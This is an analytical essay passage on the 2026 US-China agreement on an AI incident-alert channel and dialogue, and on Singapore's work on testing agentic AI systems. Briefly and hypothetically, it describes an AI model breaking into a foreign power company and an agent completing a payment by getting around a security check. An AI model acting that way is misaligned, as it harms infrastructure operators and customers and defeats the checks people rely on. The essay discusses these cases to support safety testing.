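Cooperation would matter most between the United States and China, which build the strongest models. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. That was probably wise, because the two sides would have argued about chips and might have agreed on nothing.

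Within a week, China and the US had a deal in principle. After a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

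On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The US and Chinese governments also planned to exchange good practice on testing. A week later, they had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

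An alert channel could help stop an accident from turning into a war, though it isn't research. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could correct that. The channel would work only if the American government knew about the incident, and Anthropic took months to discover one of its own incidents.

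Sharing test methods would do more for prevention, but it is harder. The best tests of hacking ability draw on security flaws and techniques that the NSA and its Chinese counterparts would rather keep secret. Tests for loss of control should be easier to share, because neither side gains if the other loses control of its models.

None of this amounts to agreement on rules. On 19 November Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). American and Chinese scientists have got further, since some from each country put their names to the Singapore Consensus.

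### What can a country without frontier developers do?

Even a small country can help prevent AI from threatening humanity. Most governments have no company like OpenAI or DeepSeek at home, and few could afford to build one, but they can study open-weight models without asking permission. They can also require their own DNA suppliers to screen orders, which nobody else will do for them.

Singapore is the best example. Its AI safety institute helped lead the language tests and also took on one of the network's open questions, how to test an AI system rather than a model. Its paper covers how to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment, and combine fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers when scoring. It recommends measuring both the result and how the system reached it. For example, an agent that completes a payment by getting around a security check should not pass.

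This is a sensible subject for Singapore, which mostly buys its AI. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when connected to the controls of a bank or power company. Singapore has its own banks and power companies, and getting permission to test their systems should be easier than persuading an American company to hand over an unreleased model.
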